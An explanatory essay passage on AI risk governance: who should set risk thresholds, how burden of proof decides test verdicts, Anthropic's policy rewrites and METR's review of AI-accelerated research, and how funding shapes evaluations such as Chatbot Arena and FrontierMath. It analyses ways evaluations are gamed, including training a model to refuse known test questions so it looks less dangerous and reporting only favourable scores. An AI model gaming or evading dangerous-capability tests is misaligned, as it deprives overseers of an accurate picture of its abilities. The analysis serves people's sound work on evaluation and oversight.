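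Some of this dispute is about facts. People would presumably worry less about an AI-assisted pandemic if they thought the chance of it was one in a billion than if they thought it was one in ten. But two people who agreed on the chance could still disagree about how to weigh a small risk to everyone against a certain injury to a few.

A company can test for both weapons and dependence, and the second test may be cheap compared with training a model, so the two camps need not always compete. They do compete over which result should stop a release. An AI company that leaves present harms off the list has decided for everyone else that those harms should not stop one.

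### Four claims to decide

Developers know the most about their models. They see a model first, know how they trained it, and can change a test quickly when it stops working. Anthropic gave up fixed tests partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

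But knowing how dangerous a model is does not give anyone the right to expose other people to the danger. The developer also profits from the release. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has reason not to look hard for misuse it can't prevent, because if it found any, it would have to admit to releasing a dangerous product.

The companies' leaders partly accept this. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are good enough.

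InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have said society should decide how far AI may exceed human abilities. They left open what role governments would have. They proposed a measure that combines perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. If society set a limit using this measure, it would still depend on OpenAI to find out whether a model had exceeded that limit.

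Independent experts can offer competence without having a product to sell. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Stanford workshop that companies routinely "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria. They also want auditors to judge companies against regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own policies, so many of the standards would still come from the industry.

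Leaving the value judgement to experts is a problem because no expertise covers it. A virologist knows far more than a bus driver about how a virus spreads, but not about how much risk of an epidemic the bus driver should accept. Experts can also share a narrow outlook. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that much of the evidence about language models and biological weapons had until recently come from groups funded by a few organisations in the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing catastrophes. Even if that evidence is sound, it may leave out other dangers.

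Elected governments have the best claim to make value judgements for a whole society. They already decide how much risk to allow from medicines and aircraft, they can compel a company that disagrees to comply, and voters can remove them. However, they often depend on the companies for information, and they have interests of their own. A government that wants powerful AI for its armed forces may tolerate risks that its citizens would not. Each government also answers only to its own voters, while an epidemic that began with Finch could kill people in countries that had no say.

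The people who would suffer the harm have a claim to decide that doesn't depend on expertise or official position. The claim is strongest for those who get little in return, such as someone who never uses Finch but could die in an epidemic it helped to cause. People at risk may also notice harms that specialists miss. In practice, though, AI affects almost everyone, and people disagree about it. Someone has to choose who speaks for them, and whoever chooses gains considerable influence over what counts as safe or risky.

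### Asking the public

AI companies have experimented with consulting the public. OpenAI has funded research on democratic input to AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants roughly matched the country's population in age, gender, income and region.

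Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned statements that had support across different opinion groups into a constitution, a set of written principles for training a model. It then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one its own staff had written.

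The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and race, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this exercise to Claude's constitution.

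The exercise is good evidence that ordinary people can write rules a developer can use, and that their rules will differ from those of the company's staff. It is much weaker evidence that they can set an acceptable level of risk, because participants only said how a chatbot should behave, which most people can judge from experience. They did not have to weigh a small chance of an epidemic against better medical advice. Anthropic helped frame the question, turned the answers into principles, and decided which principles to adopt.

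A panel on Finch would need a different design. Its members could hear from biologists, heavy users and Northgate, see the estimated risks and benefits, and then discuss how much risk they would accept. That would take days rather than minutes, and the members might still disagree.

### Dividing the work

One solution is for independent biologists to estimate how much Finch adds to the chance of an epidemic, and for a public body to make the value judgement about how much is too much. Each would do the part it has the better claim to. The public body could consult panels of this kind, and Northgate could give evidence to both the biologists and the public body.

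This division would be imperfect because the two parts depend on each other. The public body would have to say which harms matter before the experts began, and the experts might then find a harm that nobody had listed. Experts also make value judgements while they measure. If the biologists can't tell whether Finch's true ability is closer to 55 or 75, choosing the lower figure risks missing a danger and choosing the higher one risks a needless delay. They could leave that choice to others by reporting the whole range and explaining what it depends on.

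To set a tolerable level sensibly, the public body would also need to know what stronger safeguards would cost and what patients would lose if Northgate delayed Finch. Northgate would supply much of that information and would have an interest in exaggerating both, so someone independent would have to check it.

A company can separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable, even while it controls both. In its risk reports, Anthropic commits to estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining separately whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This lets a reader accept the estimate but reject the conclusion. When Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers, they can publicly dispute any of its main claims, but they can't overrule the company's decision to release the model.

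## How thresholds turn test scores into verdicts

Northgate released Finch because the model answered 62 questions correctly, below the threshold of 70. Besides setting the threshold, someone has to choose what to compare a result with and what to do when the evidence is unclear. Those choices can reverse a verdict even if the results stay the same.

### One trial, three verdicts

Suppose the biologists also run a trial with 80 people who have no laboratory experience. Each person attempts a harmless procedure that requires some of the same skills as growing a pathogen. Forty people use only the internet, and 8 of them succeed. The other 40 can also ask Finch for help, and 14 of them succeed.

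Call the success rate without Finch p₀ and the rate with it p₁. Then p₀ is 8/40, or 20%, and p₁ is 14/40, or 35%. The biologists can compare the two rates in two ways:

- as a ratio: p₁ / p₀ = 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75
- as a difference: p₁ − p₀ = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

With so few people, luck could explain some of the gap. Statisticians usually express this with a 95% interval, whose width they choose so that about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of 40, an approximate formula is:

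(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/40 + p₁(1 − p₁)/40]

This comes to 15 ± 19 points, or roughly −4 to +34, so the trial is compatible both with Finch making no difference and with Finch enabling an additional one in three novices to succeed.

Northgate could apply any of these rules to the result:

| Rule | Formula | Finch's result | Verdict | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling rule: risky if success doubles | p₁ / p₀ ≥ 2 | 1.75 | Not risky | Whoever says Finch is risky |
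| Ten-point rule: risky if success rises by 10 points | p₁ − p₀ ≥ 0.10 | 0.15 | Risky | Whoever says Finch is risky |
| Ruling-out rule: safe only if the trial rules out a 10-point rise | Upper end of the interval < 0.10 | 0.34 | Not shown to be safe | Northgate |

The doubling rule and the ten-point rule give different verdicts because a ratio depends heavily on how many people succeed without help. If 1 person in 40 had succeeded alone and 3 in 40 with Finch, success would have tripled but risen by only 5 points. Finch would then have crossed the doubling threshold but not the ten-point one, the reverse of its actual result.

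The difference is usually more informative about harm. If 1,000 people like these novices attempted the procedure, a 15-point rise would mean 150 more successes. A ratio can exaggerate a tiny danger, since doubling a success rate of one in a million makes it only two in a million. It can also hide a large danger, because the rate can't double if more than half of the novices succeed alone. A company that used the doubling rule could therefore never fail if it picked an easy enough task.

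### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof falls on whoever loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the doubling and ten-point rules, Northgate can release Finch with ordinary safeguards unless the trial shows a large enough effect. Neither rule uses the interval, so chance differences in a few people's results can change the verdict. Two more successes with Finch would have reversed the verdict under the doubling rule, and three fewer would have reversed it under the ten-point rule.

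Northgate could require even stronger evidence from its critics by calling Finch risky only if the whole interval lay above zero. The interval starts at −4, so Finch would pass, although the best estimate is that it helps 15 more novices in every 100.

The ruling-out rule is much harder for the company to pass. Even if 8 of the 40 people in each group had succeeded, the interval would have run from about −18 to +18 percentage points, and Northgate would have failed to show that Finch was safe. Northgate would need about 250 people in each group to have a four in five chance of clearing a model that truly made no difference.

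Requiring Northgate to prove that its models are safe is expensive, but it gives the company a reason to test well, because it needs a large, careful trial to do so. If critics had to prove danger instead, a small, noisy trial would suit Northgate because it would rarely prove anything. Northgate also controls the model and the testing budget, so it is better placed than anyone else to produce the evidence. But a trial of 500 people takes a long time, and some harmless models would have to wait for it.

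Anthropic's safety framework used to put much of this burden on the company. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could keep a model at the ordinary safety level, ASL-2, if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025, the company could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the stricter ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company announced at the same time that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Both decisions resemble the ruling-out rule, but "sufficiently far away" sets no number like the 10 points or the 95%, so Anthropic's staff had to judge what counted as ruling something out.

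### Does the test measure the harm?

All three rules depend on the assumption that success at a harmless procedure is evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Researchers call this construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The novices might do worse than a real attacker, who would be more determined and could practise for months, or better, because the biologists supplied materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A trial of 4,000 people would give a much narrower interval, but it could still measure something other than the ability to make a weapon.

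Northgate's hundred questions are even weaker, because someone can read a correct answer about a failed experiment and still lack the skill to repeat the experiment properly.

Anthropic met this problem with its own biology tests. When it explained the 2026 rewrite of its policy, the company wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The tested models would pass under a rule that requires proof of danger and fail under one that requires proof of safety.

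A test of AI's effect on research can go wrong in a similar way if it measures code output, because more code doesn't mean equally more research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what Anthropic's reported growth in code output implied about its researchers' productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can get through at most twice as much work, however much code the AI writes. One commenter on Kwa's analysis said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

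Some safety benchmarks may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing*, published in July 2024, the month of Anthropic's grant call, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both. If the correlation between safety scores and general ability were 0.9, differences in general ability would account for about 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9² = 0.81), and we could learn little about safety from the benchmark.

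The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. Northgate could do this without lying by training a larger model, seeing its score on a safety benchmark rise, and announcing the improvement, even though nobody at the company had worked on safety. The researchers proposed defining safety research as a set of goals that can be empirically separated from general improvements in ability.

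That proposal may be too strict. A more capable model may give fewer dangerously wrong answers about medicine, which makes its users safer whatever the cause. The finding is a concern mainly for benchmarks on which a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model, and less so for tests of dangerous abilities, such as Northgate's. Scores on those tests should rise with general ability, because a model that knows more biology can help an attacker more, and a higher score counts against the company. The correlations come from models that existed by 2024, so they can't show whether newer benchmarks have the same flaw.

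### How companies revise their thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise mattered because a company has more to lose from a strict definition once it has built a powerful model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete reported that the company had broken the promise. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the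 threshold, and that the current policy did not set these out in detail.

Anthropic was right that it had thresholds, but Obsolete had the stronger argument about the promise. A threshold without tests is like Northgate's belief that Finch would be dangerous if it could replace a specialist, before anyone had written a question or chosen the number 70. Obsolete also complained that the change was not in the main list of revisions, only in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, because the board must approve revisions and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. That process does guard against hasty changes, but it is internal to Anthropic.

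The threshold for AI that automates AI research has also moved. In March 2025 Anthropic said it would add security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, or could speed up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By July 2026 the test was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost, or cause "dramatic acceleration". A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would have met the replacement test in 2025 but not in 2026. The two policies also attach different responses to the threshold, so the change was not simply a relaxation.

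The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. GovAI describes the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with the protections required to keep risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations put the burden of proof on developers. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and that it cannot commit to all of the recommendations alone.

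Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, because a model could clearly approach one without anyone being sure that it had crossed it. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the protections it had planned for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged the strongest standard of security against model theft to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

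Transformer reported another reason from Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of this kind of policy. He said the old commitments had created pressure to underplay a model's abilities in internal risk assessments. If staff know that a high estimate will halt their own company's work, they may start to prefer a low one, perhaps without noticing. That pressure is also a reason for having someone else make the estimate.

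Defenders of the rewrite add that the policy was never as rigid as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also replaced the original four levels of risk with two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. It planned to handle persuasion through other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning.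 The revision therefore removed the thresholds that an alarmingly persuasive model could have crossed under the first version.

Companies need to correct early mistakes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early commitments to a rough first version of a product. They were often vague and came with little justification, and companies labelled many of them preliminary. On this view, the first thresholds were educated guesses, and keeping a bad guess for consistency would not make anyone safer. Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

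How often a company revises its rules is a poor guide by itself, because a company that is learning may revise as often as one that is moving a threshold to avoid crossing it. It helps to know whether a revision came before the results it affects and whether it made the rule easier to satisfy. Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite openly and before it had reached the higher levels, which counts in its favour, but the rewrite loosened the company's obligations.

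### Anthropic and AI-accelerated research

Within months, Anthropic had to apply one of its rewritten thresholds to itself. The danger in question is that AI could speed up the development of AI so much that weapons risks, sabotage and other threats arrive before anyone is ready. The threshold is met if models can replace the research staff, or if there is dramatic acceleration, which has two parts:

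1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall abilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

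"Double the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times better in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice as much work may not produce twice as much progress.

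Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rated the chance of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR criticised the report's internal staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. More seriously, METR thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR accepted the low estimate for other reasons, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so ordinary readers could not have checked it themselves.

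By the next report, in August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not believe it was yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It rated the risk as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, argues that it did so with less conviction than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

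METR began an investigation inside Anthropic two days before that report came out and continued it until 29 October. Its staff interviewed about 15 key employees and saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had not expected to find substantial acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

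METR published its findings on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It put AI's share of the acceleration at around 80%, but stressed that this number was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

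As with Finch, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The index's best estimate, 1.9, is below the threshold of 2, which would mean Anthropic had not crossed it. But the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could not rule out a doubling and critics could not prove one. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks and now works at METR, read the evidence and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold.

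The choice of baseline matters just as much. If earlier progress had been only 5% slower, the same recent growth would have counted as a doubling. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. It also raised a problem of construct validity, that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

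The choice of models also mattered. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone with access only to released models would have had a weaker case that anything had changed. Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

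On the same day, METR published a review of the August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.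 The safety argument is reasonable, since helping others develop AI faster would add to the danger that METR was measuring. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's business, so a reader can't tell which motive was behind any particular cut.

In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, the registration document for its planned share offering, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* described an updated filing more cautiously, reporting that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold, had not identified any current model as exceeding it, and was still evaluating the data. The policy allows a verdict based on a forecast because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has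 observed.

Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling may find out a year late. It also let Anthropic avoid saying that its existing models had crossed the threshold, a claim METR's figures could neither confirm nor rule out. The declaration had fewer consequences for the company than it might have had under the old policy, because Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. This fits Karnofsky's argument that people assess risks more honestly when a high estimate does not stop their work, but it fits equally well with the worry that companies find it easy to admit crossing a threshold once doing so has few consequences.

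Some of Anthropic's plans still depend on this threshold, including ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, and a review of its risk reports by at least one disinterested outside expert. The company acknowledged in its filing that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise it in time in future. It was already considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over how it develops its most advanced models.

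## What company funding does to results

Northgate could pay for an outside test of Finch and get a more reassuring result than a tester with no ties to the company would have reached, even if it asked nobody to lie. Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor can influence how a study frames its question, how it is designed, conducted and analysed, whether it selectively reports favourable results, and whether its conclusions contain "spin". A company that pays for AI tests has much the same opportunities.

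### Influence without fraud

A sponsor can choose a question that suits its product. In the trial of 80 novices, the biologists compared people who had Finch and the internet with people who had only the internet. If Northgate had asked the biologists to give everyone a good laboratory manual as well, more people would probably have succeeded without Finch, and Finch might have seemed to add less. Both comparisons are fair, but a reader who sees only the result may not notice which one Northgate funded.

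A company's choice of evaluator also affects results. Suppose one group of biologists gives a model one attempt at each question, while another gives it ten attempts and a search tool. Northgate can learn this from their earlier reports. If it hires the first group, its model will probably get a lower score for dangerous ability, even though that group would use the same method for any customer.

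The hope of repeat business can affect results most when the evidence is unclear. Finch scored 62, below the threshold of 70, but suppose 12 of the answers that the biologists marked wrong were half right. Finch would have scored 74 if they had marked those answers right. Either choice is defensible, and biologists who would like another contract next year may find the stricter marking more convincing without ever deciding to please Northgate.

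If Northgate's engineers see the questions early, they can train Finch to refuse those specific questions. Finch will then look less dangerous, even if it can still help with similar work. Even without training on the questions, the engineers can use them to compare versions of Finch and keep the one that scores best. They may mean no harm, since comparing versions is a normal part of building a model.

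After the tests are over, a company with several results can also decide which ones to publish.

### The best of several scores

Suppose Northgate wants to advertise how well Finch catches mistakes in medical notes. It has several versions of the model, and each would catch 60% of the mistakes in the long run. It tests each version on a different set of 100 notes from the same large collection, with one mistake in each note. Luck moves the scores around, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of:

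σ = √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

One version has about a 13% chance of scoring above 65, and so an 87% chance of not doing so. The chance that at least one of ten versions scores above 65 is much larger:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

If Northgate publishes only the best of N scores, the published score will average about 60 + 4.9 × c, where c is how many standard deviations the best of N scores is above the mean, on average.

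| Versions tested (N) | c | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 63 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 66 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 68 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 69 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71 |

The versions are all equally good, yet testing 20 of them adds nine points to the published score. If Northgate tested the winner again on new notes, its expected score would be 60. In practice the versions would differ somewhat, so part of the gain would be real.

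On a test of dangerous ability, Northgate would prefer the lowest score. If Finch's true score were 72, it would have a little under a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold of 70 on a single set of 100 questions. With five different sets, it would have about an 80% chance of scoring below 70 at least once. Northgate could then report that score accurately and leave out the other four.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

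Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how often each competitor would beat the others. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased models privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. It counted 10 private models tested by Google between January and March 2025, and 27 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. It found no private models from academic laboratories.

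The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that picks the best of several scores exploits that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

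Arena's estimate of the boost was smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both figures could be right, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues weakened their case by reporting their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the simulated gain, but picking the best of several noisy scores raises the expected score however much they vary.

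Arena added that the boost fades as people vote on the released model, and that private testing helps companies find their best version. The 38-point gap between the two larger models may well have been partly real. But a company announces its ranking at launch, when there are few new votes to correct it.

The operators also denied favouring anyone. They said they had published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many models as Arena had room for. In 2025 they had helped Cohere, where most of the researchers worked, test nine models. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the researchers disclosed, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

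Private testing also shows companies what Arena's visitors ask. The researchers collected 5.9% of the visitors' requests with one version of a model on the site and 19.4% with three. To test whether this data helps, they trained one model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 requests similar to Arena's, the first model won 23.5% of its comparisons and the second won 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks, which suggests that the second model had learned to please Arena's visitors without becoming more capable in general. Arena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result might not apply to a leaderboard that uses human votes.

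Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tailored to Arena's voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the version the public could download.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release, and it publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three models at a time for each company. Arena's policy includes neither measure, so readers can see that a score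 is preliminary but can't tell whether it was the highest of 2 private scores or 27.

Singh and colleagues documented unequal access rather than payment. A company could get a better Arena score by choosing among its own results, without having to buy one.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and owned it. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several other funders, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone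 else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

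The public learned of OpenAI's funding in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later clarified that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but that many had not known. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI publicly, but not why it failed to tell all the mathematicians that an AI company was involved.

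Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. An OpenAI employee replied for the company. bruce, who collected the statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified the employee only as Nat. Nat said OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. If so, OpenAI also did not use the problems to choose between versions of o3, but outsiders had no way to check.

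The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to provide a check, but Epoch AI was still preparing the set when Besiroglu wrote about it as though it existed. Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure for o3 but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the withheld set, according to The Decoder.

Even a finished set of 50 could reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 50 withheld problems and the other 250. The gap between its two scores would have a 95% margin of:

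1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 0.13

Epoch AI could mistake an unfair advantage of ten points for luck. OpenAI would also receive the withheld questions, though not their solutions, so a dishonest company could hire mathematicians to solve them.

In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which was closer to 10% than to 25%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had since changed. Either difference could have lowered the score, so the gap does not show that OpenAI gained from seeing the solutions.

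The benchmark also had errors unrelated to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A wrong answer key penalizes a model that solves the problem correctly. It can also favor a sponsor with access to the solutions, which is better placed than its rivals to notice the mistakes.

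FrontierMath now has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI runs the tests itself and normally reports scores on the private problems. These are hidden from the public, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, as Epoch AI now discloses on the results page.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath has not kept its models ahead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest group of problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This is good evidence that Epoch AI does not rig the results for its sponsor. OpenAI's access may still have raised GPT-5.5's score, since we don't know what the model would have scored without it.

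Epoch AI promised in January 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. It now lists its paid work for AI companies, which includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. OpenAI has returned as a customer for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool to check answers to unsolved problems. Epoch AI says most of its money comes from grants and donations and that it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

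These disclosures are unusually thorough, but they have gaps. Epoch AI gives dollar amounts for most of its donors, but it names its company customers without saying how much they pay, so readers can't tell how much it depends on each one. It may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000.

### Drug trials

Neither FrontierMath nor Chatbot Arena shows how much a company's money changes results, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. In medicine, researchers can compare thousands of trials, some funded by manufacturers and others by governments or charities.

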